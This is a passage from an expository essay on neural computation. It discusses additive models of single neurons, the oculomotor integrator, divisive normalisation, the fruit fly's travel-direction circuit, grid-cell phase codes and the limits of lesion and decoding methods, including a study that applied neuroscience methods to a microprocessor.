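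Dehghani's example has three variables, which we can think of as cells that are each active half the time. In about 97% of time windows, an odd number of them are active, so either one or all three. Knowing only cell 2 or only cell 3 doesn't help predict cell 1. But someone who knows both can predict cell 1 almost perfectly, because it is nearly always active when cells 2 and 3 match and silent when they differ. Knowing both removes 0.823 bits of the 1 bit of uncertainty about cell 1. No pair of cells shows any of this relation, so a model like Lynn's, given cells 2 and 3 as inputs, would explain none of cell 1's activity.

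If the cells behave as before but an observer can't see cells 2 and 3 separately and records only whether they match, this merged variable agrees with cell 1 in about 97% of windows. All 0.823 bits are now an ordinary relation between two variables, and the same kind of model now explains 82% of cell 1's variability. If the observer instead records only whether cells 2 and 3 are both active, 0.261 bits remain.

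Something similar could happen in a real recording. A fourth cell might become active whenever cells 2 and 3 match. If the recording includes that cell, a single weight on it predicts cell 1 very well. A researcher can't tell from that weight whether cell 1 receives the result from the fourth cell or computes it in its own dendrites.

Dehghani's other example is a model neuron with three synapses on each of two branches. It fires 6% of the time, and each branch with all three synapses active adds 40 percentage points. The table shows how well an additive model, which gives each input a separate effect, describes this neuron at three levels of detail.

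| What the observer records | Information about firing | Share of that information the additive model captures | Share of all variability it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six synapses | 0.157 bits | 55.0% | 13.6% |
| Number active on each branch, with 3 counted as 2 | 0.029 bits | 96.1% | 4.3% |
| Average of the two branches | 0.024 bits | 100% | 3.7% |

In the second row, the observer can't distinguish two active synapses from three, even though only three trigger a special response from the neuron. Most of the information about combinations is gone, so what remains looks almost perfectly additive. The last row has only one variable left, so there is nothing for it to combine with.

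This loss of information can't explain Lynn's result, because Lynn's percentages correspond to the last column, which falls to 3.7% in the example but exceeds 90% in the mouse recordings. Dehghani accepts that the example isn't a model of those recordings. The three-cell example is more relevant to Lynn's result because it shows that a simple model can predict well at a coarse scale even when the underlying mechanism depends entirely on a combination.

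### What the entropy measure can't identify

A simple model can also score well because the inputs that would expose its errors are rare. Safaai and Sabatini (2026), in *Feature leakage and the identifiability of direct-dependency entropy models of neural activity*, examine this problem in models like Lynn's. Suppose a neuron computes XOR on two independent inputs, each active in 5% of windows. XOR and OR differ only when both inputs are active, which happens in one window in 400, so a weighted sum that computes OR will score very well. In one of the paper's simulations, the additive model scored 0.86 out of 1 on an XOR-like neuron when some input combinations were rare, and 0 when all four were equally common.

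Correlated inputs can also hide the effects of combinations. Safaai and Sabatini simulated neurons that responded only to combinations of inputs, with no separate effect of any one input. When the inputs were either on or off and strongly correlated, the additive model still captured about 84% of the recoverable information. A model that included combinations predicted new data better, so the effects that the additive model missed could still be detected.

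They then took small tables of responses from real recordings in CA1, another part of the hippocampus. They kept the measured response to each combination of inputs fixed and recalculated the score as though every combination were equally common. The score changed substantially in about half of the tables that had first looked additive. The researchers had deliberately chosen tables where this was likely, and they say the result doesn't estimate how many neural responses depend on combinations. But the effect remained in a control that didn't choose inputs by how well they predicted the output.

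How much this weakens Lynn's evidence depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how a neuron usually behaves in an animal should give most weight to the input combinations that usually occur. Lynn's percentages are informative for that purpose, and weighting every combination equally would misrepresent the mouse's normal activity. Under the causal definition, however, a claim about which function the neuron computes also covers rare and untried inputs. A high score on ordinary activity can't distinguish a neuron that computes OR from one that computes XOR but seldom receives both inputs at once.

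### The recording that would decide

Lynn's percentages don't conflict with the dendrite recordings. A dendrite can keep an old pattern while the cell body fires in a new one, and a model that predicts the cell body's activity need not include the dendrite. The percentages also don't conflict with the work on dendritic XOR and trained model neurons, which is about what a neuron could do. A conflict would arise if someone inferred from the percentages that the neuron itself only adds up its inputs. Dehghani, and Safaai and Sabatini, give good reasons not to infer that, but they don't show that the neurons in Lynn's data do anything more complicated.

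Losonczy's recordings and those of Wong-Campos and colleagues come closest to a direct conflict, since both measured voltage in the dendrites of living mice. The cells and tasks differed, so both could be right. Recording the cortical neurons while mice learn a new environment would help show whether learning or cell type explains the difference in results.

Safaai and Sabatini say that finding out how much of a neuron's activity depends on combinations of its inputs requires recording the neuron together with all of its inputs. Researchers could then fit a weighted sum to part of the recording and test whether adding combinations improves its predictions for the rest. Cornejo and colleagues put the number of excitatory inputs to a pyramidal neuron in layers 2 and 3 at around 8,000, and current methods are far from being able to record them all. *Voltage imaging as a window into neural computation*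 explains that strong light bleaches the sensors, which limits how long a recording can last, and that imaging fast enough to follow voltage limits how many cells researchers can record at once.

Even a complete recording would miss combinations of inputs that rarely occur, so researchers would also need to activate chosen synapses in an awake animal. They could then test whether the neuron fires when two active inputs share a branch but not when the same inputs are paired across branches, which is the pattern from the previous section that no point neuron can match. If the branches are responsible, blocking local spikes in the dendrites should remove the difference. If the animal also made more mistakes on a task that depends on the neuron, this would be strong evidence that the animal uses the computation.

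## Small circuits of neurons

Some small circuits in fish and insects are easier to study than a single pyramidal neuron in a living brain. These circuits contain only a few dozen cells, and researchers know what their inputs and outputs correspond to and can switch particular groups of cells on or off. Like the three-unit XOR network, a circuit can do things that none of its cells can do alone.

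### Holding the eyes still

To turn the eyes to one side, the brain sends the eye muscles a burst of signals that controls how fast the eyes turn. If they turn at 200 degrees per second for 0.05 seconds, they end up 10 degrees from where they started. But they slide back toward the centre unless the muscles keep pulling, so the brain also needs a steady signal for the new position. Position is the running total of velocity, or, in calculus, its integral. A circuit called the *oculomotor integrator* turns the velocity signal into a position signal.

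A single neuron would do this badly because its activity leaks away. Let r be its firing rate, I its input and τ (tau) the time its activity takes to fall to 37% once the input stops. Then

τ dr/dt = −r + I.

If τ is 0.1 seconds, only 5% of the activity is left after 0.3 seconds. But suppose the neurons in a circuit excite one another, so that activity r returns as extra input wr:

τ dr/dt = −r + wr + I = −(1 − w)r + I

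The feedback cancels most of the leak, which lengthens the time constant from τ to τ/(1 − w). With w = 0.99, a time constant of 0.1 seconds becomes 10 seconds. With w = 1, the feedback cancels the leak entirely, and the circuit keeps a perfect running total of its input.

The table shows what happens to eyes that start 10 degrees from the centre, if their position follows the circuit's activity.

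| Feedback w | Time constant | Eye position after 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 seconds | 0° |
| 0.9 | 1 second | 1.4° |
| 0.98 | 5 seconds | 6.7° |
| 0.99 | 10 seconds | 8.2° |
| 1 | No leak | 10° |
| 1.01 | Activity grows | 12.2° |

Small errors in w therefore matter a lot. Lowering w from 0.99 to 0.98 halves the time constant, and any value above 1 makes the eyes drift outward faster and faster.

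Real integrators have to hold the eyes still for several seconds. Gonçalves, Arrenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator*, explain that the goldfish's integrator has about 40 neurons, split between the left and right sides of the hindbrain. The neurons' firing rates change in proportion to eye position and stay steady even when the fish can't see. Theorists call this arrangement a *line attractor* because the circuit's activity can rest at any point along a line, and each point corresponds to an eye position. In Gonçalves and colleagues' models, changing the parameters by as little as 1% disrupted the line.

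It is not obvious how an animal keeps its feedback so precise. *Plasticity and tuning by visual feedback* proposes that the brain tunes the feedback using an external error signal. For example, when the eyes drift, the image slides across the retina, and the direction of the slide could indicate whether the feedback is too weak or too strong.

There is good evidence that the feedback exists. In *Predicting modular functions and neural coding of behavior*, Vishwanathan, Sood and colleagues (2024) mapped the connections in the brainstem of a larval zebrafish and found that the neurons for eye movement form the kind of loops the theory requires.

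However, several different circuits could hold the eyes equally well. Each side might excite itself, or the two sides might inhibit each other, so that quieting one makes the other more active. Gonçalves and colleagues distinguished between such models by using light to inhibit or excite neurons in zebrafish. Briefly inhibiting one side of the integrator shifted the eyes toward the centre when they were turned to that side. Briefly exciting that side shifted them toward the centre when they were turned the other way. The shift persisted after the pulse of light, as expected if the circuit stores the position itself rather than passing on a signal from elsewhere. Only a model with strong feedback within each side and weak links between the sides explained all the results. In that model, disturbances make the eyes drift toward the centre instead of toward an extreme.

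### Dividing by the neighbours' activity

The integrator adds up signals over time. Circuits can also divide one signal by another, as in *divisive normalisation*, where a neuron's response to its preferred input is divided by the pooled activity of the neurons around it. A common form of the rule is

R = R_max × D / (σ + sum of all the D's),

where R is the neuron's response, D is the drive it receives from its own input, R_max is its highest possible response and σ is a constant that keeps the response small when every input is weak. (Many versions also raise σ and each D to a power.)

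Suppose one neuron responds most strongly to vertical stripes and another to horizontal ones. Each neuron's drive equals the contrast of the stripes it responds to most strongly, R_max is 100 and σ is 10.

| Vertical contrast | Horizontal contrast | "Vertical" neuron | "Horizontal" neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 83 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| 20 | 10 | 50 | 25 |
| 80 | 40 | 62 | 31 |

Adding horizontal stripes nearly halves the "vertical" neuron's response, although horizontal stripes alone would never make it fire. Between the last two rows, the contrasts quadruple but the responses rise by less than a quarter, and one neuron still responds twice as much as the other. Over a wide range of contrasts, the neurons can therefore signal which stripes are stronger without reaching their maximum firing rate.

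We can tell division from subtraction by testing a new input. In the example above, horizontal stripes with a contrast of 50 lowered the response by 38. Faint vertical stripes with a contrast of 5 produce a response of 33 on their own. Subtracting 38 from that would silence the neuron, while division would leave a response of about 8.

In *Is the Brain a Computer?*, the neuroscientist Halassa calls divisive normalisation one of the most thoroughly characterised computations in the brain and says researchers have found it in visual cortex, auditory cortex and the sense of smell. He attributes the division to inhibitory neurons. If he is right, silencing the inhibition that the horizontal stripes cause should raise the response in the second row from 45 back toward 83. Without such a test, a good fit to the formula doesn't show that inhibition causes the division, because synapses that tire,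 or cells that saturate earlier in the pathway, could produce a similar curve.

### A compass in the fly's brain

Fruit flies have a ring of tissue near the middle of the brain that works as a compass. According to Halassa, Vivek Jayaraman's laboratory found in 2015 that a "bump" of activity moves around this ring as the fly turns. The cells that carry the bump are called EPG neurons, and the fly's wiring diagram, or *connectome*, contains 46 of them. The bump persists in darkness and returns to the correct position when landmarks reappear.

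The standard explanation is a *ring attractor*. If each neuron excites its neighbours and inhibits neurons farther away, only one bump can persist. The bump can rest anywhere because the connections are the same all the way around. Its resting states are much like the eye integrator's line of resting states bent into a circle. Signals about turning push the bump around this circle. Halassa adds that divisive normalisation keeps the bump from growing or spreading.

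But a fly doesn't always travel in the direction it faces. In a crosswind, it may face north and drift northeast. To keep track of where it has been, it needs its direction of travel in the world, which is its heading plus the angle between its body and its movement.

If a fly has a heading of 20 degrees and travels 30 degrees to the right of its body, its travel direction is 20 + 30 = 50 degrees. Its neurons can't add these numbers directly because the heading is represented by the position of a bump of neural activity. *Building an allocentric travelling direction signal via vector computation* (Lyu, Abbott and Maimon, 2022) showed how a circuit in the fly gets the travel direction by adding waves.

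### How the waves add up

A wave of activity across a row of neurons can represent an arrow, with the wave's height as the arrow's length and the position of the wave's peak as the arrow's angle. When two such waves have the same wavelength, adding them neuron by neuron gives the wave for the sum of the two arrows.

The fly has four populations of neurons that each carry a copy of the heading bump, smoothed into a wave. Two of them, made up of PFNd neurons, respond most when the fly moves forward and to the left or forward and to the right. The other two, made up of PFNv neurons, respond most to movement backward and to either side. The circuit performs three operations:

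1. It scales each wave by how far the fly's movement points in that population's preferred direction. These directions are at about 45, −45, 135 and −135 degrees from the body, with angles to the right counted as positive.
2. It shifts each wave by the same angle, so that the peak is at the heading plus 45 degrees, for example.
3. It adds the four waves in a fifth group of neurons, called hΔB. The new peak is at the direction of travel.

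In symbols, let H be the heading, T the angle of travel from the body and φ the preferred direction of a population. Its wave at position θ is

A cos(θ − H − φ), with A = cos(T − φ),

and A counts as 0 when the cosine is negative. Adding the four waves gives cos(θ − H − T), which peaks at H + T.

For the fly with a heading of 20 degrees and travel at 30 degrees, the forward-right wave has a height of cos(−15°) = 0.966 and peaks at 20 + 45 = 65 degrees. The forward-left wave has a height of cos(75°) = 0.259 and peaks at 20 − 45 = −25 degrees. Both backward waves have a height of 0. The table gives the waves at five positions, measured from their average level, so values can be negative.

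| Position | Forward-right wave | Forward-left wave | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0.683 | 0.183 | 0.866 |
| 35° | 0.837 | 0.129 | 0.966 |
| 50° | 0.933 | 0.067 | 1.000 |
| 65° | 0.966 | 0.000 | 0.966 |
| 80° | 0.933 | −0.067 | 0.866 |

The sum peaks at 50 degrees. If the fly turns 90 degrees to the right and still drifts at 30 degrees from the direction it faces, every wave shifts by 90 degrees, so the sum peaks at 140 degrees.

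The fly would need only two waves if a wave could have a negative height. *Neuronal calcium spikes enable vector inversion in the Drosophila brain* explains that these neurons can signal only when they are excited, so the fly needs a separate population for each end of each axis. Unlike those in the example, the real populations don't fall completely silent, but this makes little difference because equal waves that peak on opposite sides cancel.

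The scaling step is a multiplication. In a parallel study, *Transforming representations of movement from body- to world-centric space*, Lu, Behbahani and colleagues recorded from PFNd neurons in walking flies. The firing rate rose more steeply with speed when the fly faced the neuron's preferred direction, as expected if the neuron multiplies speed by a heading signal. A weighted sum of the two would give the same slope for every heading.

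### What the wiring diagram confirmed

The waves add up correctly only if the wiring shifts them by the right angles. If the two forward shifts were 20 and −20 degrees instead of 45 and −45, the fly in the example would get about 32 degrees instead of 50. With no shifts, it would get 20 degrees, which is its heading.

The anatomy explains how the shifts arise. Neurons from the left and right sides of the brain connect to the next structure with an offset of about an eighth of its width, in opposite directions. The full width represents a circle, so each offset shifts a wave by about 45 degrees. The hΔB neurons shift the backward waves by another 180 degrees, because each one receives signals at one end and has its output end half the structure's width away. The PFNd neurons connect mostly to the output end and the PFNv neurons to the receiving end, so only the backward waves are carried across.

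Lyu and colleagues used the connectome to calculate shifts of 44.5, −41.5, −131.5 and 136.5 degrees, which are very close to those the model requires. With those values, the fly in the example would get 49.8 degrees.

Halassa writes that "the connectome was the proof", which slightly overstates the case. Lyu and colleagues already knew about the 45-degree shifts from anatomical work published in 2015, and they worked out the 135-degree shifts partly from the connectome. They also rotated the four measured angles together to line them up with the model. The test is therefore the spacing between the angles, which could have been anything but came out at 86, 90, 92 and 92 degrees. The agreement with the model is impressive, but it isn't a blind prediction that someone later confirmed.

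Lu and colleagues came closer to predicting a result before measuring it. They built a model with 40 PFNd, 20 PFNv and 19 hΔB neurons, took the connections from the connectome, and calculated where the hΔB bump should be for each direction of travel. Then they imaged the hΔB neurons in walking flies and found the bump where they had calculated it would be.

### The five checks

The first of the five checks requires a map fixed in advance. Here the inputs are the position of the heading bump and the direction of movement relative to the body, and the output is the position of the hΔB bump, which can be read with almost no calculation. The simplest version of Lyu and colleagues' model has no parameters fitted to the output.

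The circuit also does well on new inputs. Lyu and colleagues fixed flies in place and surrounded them with moving dots that simulated flight in six directions. The hΔB bump was typically about 10 degrees from the simulated direction of travel and about 109 degrees from the heading. Lu and colleagues used a looming dark object to make walking flies back away. The hΔB bump jumped about halfway across its structure, as it should for a reversal, while the heading bump did not move. The claim should be limited to direction, though. In a full velocity signal, the bump would also grow with speed in the same way for every direction of travel, but in Lyu and colleagues' flies it grew mainly for forward travel.

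On intervention, the evidence is unusually good. Lyu and colleagues changed different parts of the circuit and compared the results with the model:

| Change to the circuit | What the model predicts | What happened to the travel bump |
|---|---|---|
| Block the output of the heading neurons | Loses contact with the outside world | Remained, but no longer followed a landmark |
| Silence the backward populations | Lies closer to the heading | Lay closer to the heading |
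| Excite the backward populations | Points backward | Moved about 180° from the heading |
| Inhibit the forward populations | Points backward | Moved about 180° from the heading |

For technical reasons, they measured this bump in neurons that receive their main input from hΔB, not in hΔB itself. They also had to exclude about 70% of the flies in the flight experiments because those flies flew poorly. Even so, general damage would not easily explain why two different changes both turned the bump around.

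The case for medium-independence is fairly good. The circuit relies mainly on moving images during flight, and mainly on signals from the legs or copies of the commands to move them during walking. Maley could object, as he did about spikes from the eye and ear, that this concerns only what causes the activity. The interventions are a better answer to him, because neurons later in the circuit responded as the arithmetic predicts when researchers altered the waves with light and with added ion channels. But nobody has replaced part of the circuit with something other than neurons.

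The evidence is weakest on whether the fly uses the circuit's output. Lu and colleagues put flies in a dark, ring-shaped channel and used light to activate their sugar-sensing neurons at one place. When the light stopped, normal flies wandered off and later returned to search around that place. Flies with disrupted PFNd neurons also searched, but often in the wrong place. This suggests that the circuit helps flies keep track of where they are. However, PFNd neurons may also affect behavior by other routes, and nobody in these two studies altered the hΔB signal alone and tested the effect on navigation.

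Other studies have found circuits in the fly that could use such a signal. *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* (Mussells Pires, Abbott and Maimon) describes one that compares the fly's heading with its goal and produces a signal for which way to turn. *PFL1 neurons transform a vector from an allocentric reference frame* (Gorko, 2025) reports neurons that convert a direction in the world back into one relative to the body. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the fly might compare its direction of travel with a goal, or add it up over time to remember its position, but they didn't show that it does either.

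### Why the fly is a better case than a pendulum

A pendulum also follows an equation. The time it takes to swing back and forth is proportional to the square root of its length, so a one-metre pendulum takes about two seconds and a four-metre one takes about four. Under the causal definition, a pendulum computes square roots in the same trivial way that a thrown ball computes squares.

The fly circuit differs from a pendulum in two ways. The four waves, the shifts and the sum correspond to separate parts of the circuit, and changing one part has the effect that the arithmetic predicts. A pendulum has no separate part that works out the square root and could be disabled on its own. The fly circuit can also be wrong, whereas a pendulum that swings at an unexpected rate hasn't made a mistake. The flies surrounded by moving dots weren't going anywhere, yet their brains signalled a direction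 of travel.

### Could it be just a control loop?

A critic can accept all this and reply that a working control loop need not compute, as the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued using the steam engine's Watt governor. In the comments on Halassa's essay, a reader raised the governor as a harder comparison than the pendulum, because the governor's parts control what happens next, yet many people would still deny that they represent anything. The reader also noted that damage to a circuit can show only that it is *necessary*. Navigation also needs a power supply, which doesn't represent a heading.

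The point about the power supply doesn't fit the evidence well. Cutting the power to a navigation system stops it or makes it erratic. Exciting the backward populations instead gave the fly a clear signal that pointed in the wrong direction, and the model had predicted that direction.

The governor is a better comparison. The fly circuit still works when its feedback loop is broken, as it was when the moving dots didn't respond to the fly's attempts to steer, but this doesn't distinguish it from a governor. If someone disconnected a governor from its engine and spun it by hand, its arms would still rise with speed.

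More importantly, the fly circuit combines two quantities that vary independently, while the governor responds only to the engine's speed. A heading of 20 degrees with travel at 30 degrees relative to that heading, a heading of 50 with travel straight ahead, and a heading of 80 with travel at −30 should all produce a bump at 50 degrees. The hΔB neurons therefore signal something that neither input carries alone. The fly's heading bump also persists in the dark, whereas the governor's arms drop when the engine stops.

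A device can be both a control loop and a computer, so none of this proves that the governor doesn't compute. But the critic is right that successful steering alone is poor evidence of computation. The better evidence for the fly comes from inside the circuit, where researchers can identify the steps and change them. The critic's reply is strongest when support from the fifth check is weak. If nothing used the travel bump, the circuit would still turn two angles into a third, but there would be little reason to call that its function.

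### The verdict under each definition

| | Mapping | Causal | Representational | Mechanistic | Digital | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye-position integrator | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes, on most readings | No | No |
| Divisive normalisation | Yes | Yes | Needs separate evidence | Probably | No | No |
| Fly's travel-direction circuit | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably | No | No |

All three meet the causal definition, and the equations describe fairly precisely what they compute. The claim about divisive normalisation is safest when it covers only the relation between input and response, because several mechanisms could produce the division.

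The integrator and the fly circuit are among the best candidates in biology for meeting Shagrir's version of the representational definition, because their workings mirror relations in the world. The integrator's position signal is the running total of its velocity signal, just as the position of the eyes is the running total of their velocity. The fly's waves add together as movements in the world do. Someone who thinks that a governor's arms represent nothing could also deny that these signals are representations, but would have to explain how a stationary fly's signal about its direction of travel can be wrong. Divisive normalisation needs separate evidence because the formula alone doesn't specify what a neuron's activity stands for.

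Under the mechanistic definition, the integrator has the clearest function because its output holds the eyes in place, and pulses of light can shift its stored position much as natural signals do. The case for the fly circuit would be equally strong if altering the hΔB signal alone made the fly navigate in the wrong direction.

None of the circuits works on strings of symbols, so none of them meets the digital definition. The integrator can hold a value for several seconds, but the value can lie anywhere within a range and tends to drift. They aren't universal computers either. The fly's wiring fixes the angles of its four waves, and the fly has no known way to load a different calculation into the same neurons.

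## Brain regions

The fly's travel-direction circuit has two known inputs, one known output and an equation that connects them. These are much harder to specify for a whole brain region, and a region doesn't necessarily compute anything as a whole just because its circuits do.

Anyone who claims a region itself computes something should therefore be able to say where the region ends, which signals enter and leave it, and what single function relates them. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, suggest a demanding test. By this test, someone understands a region when they can describe its inputs, its outputs and the transformation between them accurately enough for an artificial part to replace it.

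### Position as a set of phases

The best mammalian candidates are probably the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of its input. A place cell in the hippocampus typically fires in one part of a small enclosure, while a *grid cell* in the medial entorhinal cortex fires at many places, which form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor.

Grid cells belong to groups called *modules*. The lattices of cells in the same module have the same spacing but are shifted relative to one another. The active cells in a module therefore indicate the animal's *phase*, its position within one repeat of the pattern, but not which repeat it is in.

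Several modules together can resolve this. Halassa compares them to overlapping rulers with different tick intervals. Suppose a corridor has 60 positions, numbered 0 to 59, and three modules repeat every 3, 4 and 5 positions. Each module's phase is the remainder after dividing the position by that module's spacing.

| Position | Phase at spacing 3 | Phase at spacing 4 | Phase at spacing 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
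| 17 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 29 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 32 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 37 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 77 (past the end) | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A phase of 2 in the first module leaves 20 candidates: 2, 5, 8 and so on. A phase of 1 in the second module reduces them to 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53, and a phase of 2 in the third leaves only 17. Two positions share all three phases only if they differ by a common multiple of 3, 4 and 5, the smallest of which is 60. Twelve cells, one for each phase, can therefore distinguish 60 positions. If the spacings share a factor, the phases repeat sooner. With spacings of 4 and 6, for example, they repeat after 12 positions, not 24.

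This code makes it easy to keep track of movement. If the animal walks four steps forward from 17, each module adds 4 to its phase and drops any whole repeats. That gives 0, 1 and 1, which are the phases of position 21. *Using Grid Cells for Navigation* describes how a brain could also calculate the distance to a goal from the goal's phases. But a small error in one module can cause a large error in position. If the third module slips by one at position 17, the phases become 2, 1 and 3, which belong to position 53.

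*Place-cell capacity and volatility with grid-like inputs* (Yim, Sadun and colleagues, 2021) models a place cell as a threshold unit that receives signals from grid cells. If the three grid cells active at position 17 each have a weight of 1, a unit with a threshold of 3 fires only at 17. Lowering the threshold to 2 makes it fire at nine other positions as well.

Such a unit can't fire at just any set of positions. For example, grid cells with spacings of 2 and 3 can separate six positions, but the unit can't fire at only positions 1 and 2. Positions 4 and 5 use the same four grid cells as positions 1 and 2, paired differently, so the unit's inputs at 4 and 5 add up to the same total as its inputs at 1 and 2. If the summed input passes the threshold at both 1 and 2, it must also pass at 4, 5 or both.

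### What grid cells do in rodents

Most of the evidence for this code comes from rodents. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues recorded hundreds of grid cells at once in rats (*Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, 2022). A floor has two dimensions, so a module needs two phases. Each phase runs in a circle, and two circles together make a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The activity lay on a torus in all six modules while the rats foraged, in five during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. The rats weren't moving about while they slept, so connections within the network probably keep the activity on the torus, as in the fly's ring attractor.

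The reference point for the phases is less clear. In *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* (2025), Peng, Throm and colleagues trained mice to leave a home base, find a lever and return, often in darkness. The 931 grid cells they recorded had regular lattices when the mice foraged at random, but not during this task, when the lattice shifted to line up with the lever each time it moved. The direction signal in the grid cells also drifted in the dark, and the drift predicted which way a mouse would head for home. Peng and colleagues conclude that grid cells estimate position in several local frames and don't act as a global positioning system. In the corridor example, "17" would mean 17 steps from whatever starting point the animal last used.

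*Spatial periodicity in grid cell firing* offers a rival account in which grid cells encode trajectories, and their firing forms a lattice only when the frame of reference stays fixed.

These results support the claim that a module of grid cells tracks movement, but they don't show that the whole entorhinal cortex has one function. Only 16% of the neurons that Peng and colleagues recorded qualified as grid cells. Other neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex signal speed, heading or a nearby boundary.

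The inputs and outputs are also hard to separate. The hippocampus and entorhinal cortex each send signals to the other, so neither is simply the input. *Navigational Strategies and Their Neural Correlates* reports that when researchers disrupt the grid by silencing the medial septum, place cells still fire in their preferred locations, at a lower rate. This suggests that the hippocampus doesn't get its map entirely from grid cells. Silencing the hippocampus also disrupts grid cells, and according to *Impaired speed encoding and grid cell periodicity*, so does silencing part of the thalamus.

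In *The medial entorhinal cortex is necessary for the stimulus control*, Allison, Moore and colleagues (2023) damaged the medial entorhinal cortex in seven mice, then rotated the landmarks around them by 90 degrees. The locations where place cells fired no longer followed distant landmarks but still followed nearby objects. Information about nearby objects must reach the hippocampus another way, perhaps through the lateral entorhinal cortex.

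### Grid-like signals in people

Recording grid cells requires electrodes in the brain, so the few human recordings come from epilepsy patients whose surgeons had implanted them. Most human evidence comes from fMRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen and averages over many cells. As a person moves through a virtual world, the signal from the entorhinal cortex varies slightly with the direction of movement, peaking at six directions 60 degrees apart, like those along a triangular lattice. *Grid-like entorhinal representation of an abstract value space during prospective decision making* applies the same analysis to people making decisions about values, with no physical space involved.

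It isn't clear how grid cells would produce this signal. Bin Khalid, Reifenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative modeling of the emergence of macroscopic grid-like representations*, simulated three explanations:

- Some grid cells may also prefer certain directions of travel, aligned with the lattice.
- Grid cells may respond less when they have just fired, which happens more often along some directions.
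- Neighbouring grid cells may have similar phases.

The first explanation worked best. The third had no clear support, and existing data from cells couldn't settle whether the second was right. Whichever is right, a signal that depends on direction doesn't reveal an animal's phase at several spacings, so the scans are compatible with the code in the table above but don't test it.

### Damage, imaging and decoding

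If damage to a region impairs an ability, something about the region mattered for that ability, but the region didn't necessarily carry it out. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, describe two complications. Damage can disturb distant regions, even ones with no direct connection to the injured site. And in the *Sprague effect*, a second injury elsewhere partly or fully restores an ability that the first one took away, which suggests that the first region was necessary only while the second was intact.

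Strokes also tend to damage neighbouring areas together, so an area can seem necessary for a function only because it was damaged along with one that is. In *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024) took the real injuries of 581 stroke patients, invented functions that depended on one or two of 41 brain areas, and tested which methods could identify those areas. Methods that considered one area at a time picked out several areas even when only one mattered. Methods that considered all the areas jointly did considerably better, although an earlier comparison of 13 methods had found none that was clearly best.

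Finding the brain region responsible for a function may explain little about how the region performs it. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* offers a parable in which a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers with hammer damage and finds that those with display problems all have damage to the video card. The neuropsychologist has correctly linked the display to the video card, but hasn't explained how the card produces a picture.

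Imaging shows where brain activity changes during a task, without relying on injuries. But a region's activity is a poor guide to its importance for the task. An orchestra's conductor makes no sound, yet the players may lose their timing without one. If a violinist is missing, the other violinists can usually cover. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* uses an orchestra to explain causal contribution.

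In *decoding*, researchers train a program to read something, such as an animal's position, from neural activity. Success shows that the activity carries the information, but not that the rest of the brain uses it. A program could in principle recognise a face from activity in the retina, but few people would say that the retina recognises faces. Peng and colleagues' decoding is stronger evidence than most because the drift they decoded predicted what the mice did. But a faulty heading signal elsewhere could have caused both the drift and the behaviour. Clark and Nolan (2024), in *Task-anchored grid cell firing is selectively associated with successful path integration-dependent behaviour*, found a similar correlation between grid cell firing and success in a memory task.

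### Looking for Donkey Kong in a microchip

Jonas and Kording tested such methods on a machine that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I used this chip, and an early Atari console used a nearly identical version. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the connections of 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording used a simulation based on this work to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which they treated as the chip's three "behaviors". They simulated ten seconds of each game, with nobody playing.

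An engineer would explain that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two numbers to a circuit that adds them. The question was whether neuroscientists' methods would lead to anything like this explanation.

Jonas and Kording's first method was to damage the chip. They disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

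| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game failed | 1,565 |
| One game failed | 186 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
| All three games failed | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the total.) Someone who didn't know about computers might conclude that some of the 186 were "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors belong to simple parts, such as adders, that any program can use. A transistor could end up in this group because only one of the three games needed it while starting up, and a fourth game might need it too.

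They also tried several methods that rely on recorded activity:

- Some transistors switched on more often when the latest pixel had a particular brightness, much as a neuron in the visual system might respond to light. The five examples in the paper had no direct role in setting the brightness.
- Average activity in different parts of the chip showed rhythms that looked like brain waves, but they were by-products of the computation.
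- *Granger causality* tests whether past activity in one part helps predict later activity in another. It correctly found that the registers, which store numbers, affect a part called the accumulator. In Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.
- A method that reduced all the activity to six patterns found some that followed the chip's clock and one that followed its switching between reading and writing memory.

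The last result is a success for decoding, since the chip uses both signals. But someone who knew about them still wouldn't know how the chip adds two numbers or what an instruction is.

The experiment failed partly because each game uses many of the chip's parts at once, so comparing games didn't isolate any operation. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from damaging the chip if it had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. A hypothesis would also have helped, because someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for one.

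### Is a chip a fair test?

The obvious objection is that a chip is very unlike a brain, and Jonas and Kording list many differences themselves. Neurons are slower than transistors, work in parallel on a far larger scale, have many more inputs and come in hundreds of types. They also evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip in a few years.

The most important difference between the chip and a brain is probably that the chip was designed to run any program. Donkey Kong differs from Pitfall in the instructions stored in memory, so there was no Donkey Kong part of the chip to find. Nervous systems can have parts that serve one purpose, such as the circuit that holds a fish's eyes still. This is a good reason to trust damage experiments more in brains than in processors. It gives less reason to trust the other methods, which produced plausible rhythms and preferences in the chip even though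 they meant little there.

Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out another difference. An engineer can work up from transistors to larger modules, but nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether the brain has a hierarchy like a chip's.

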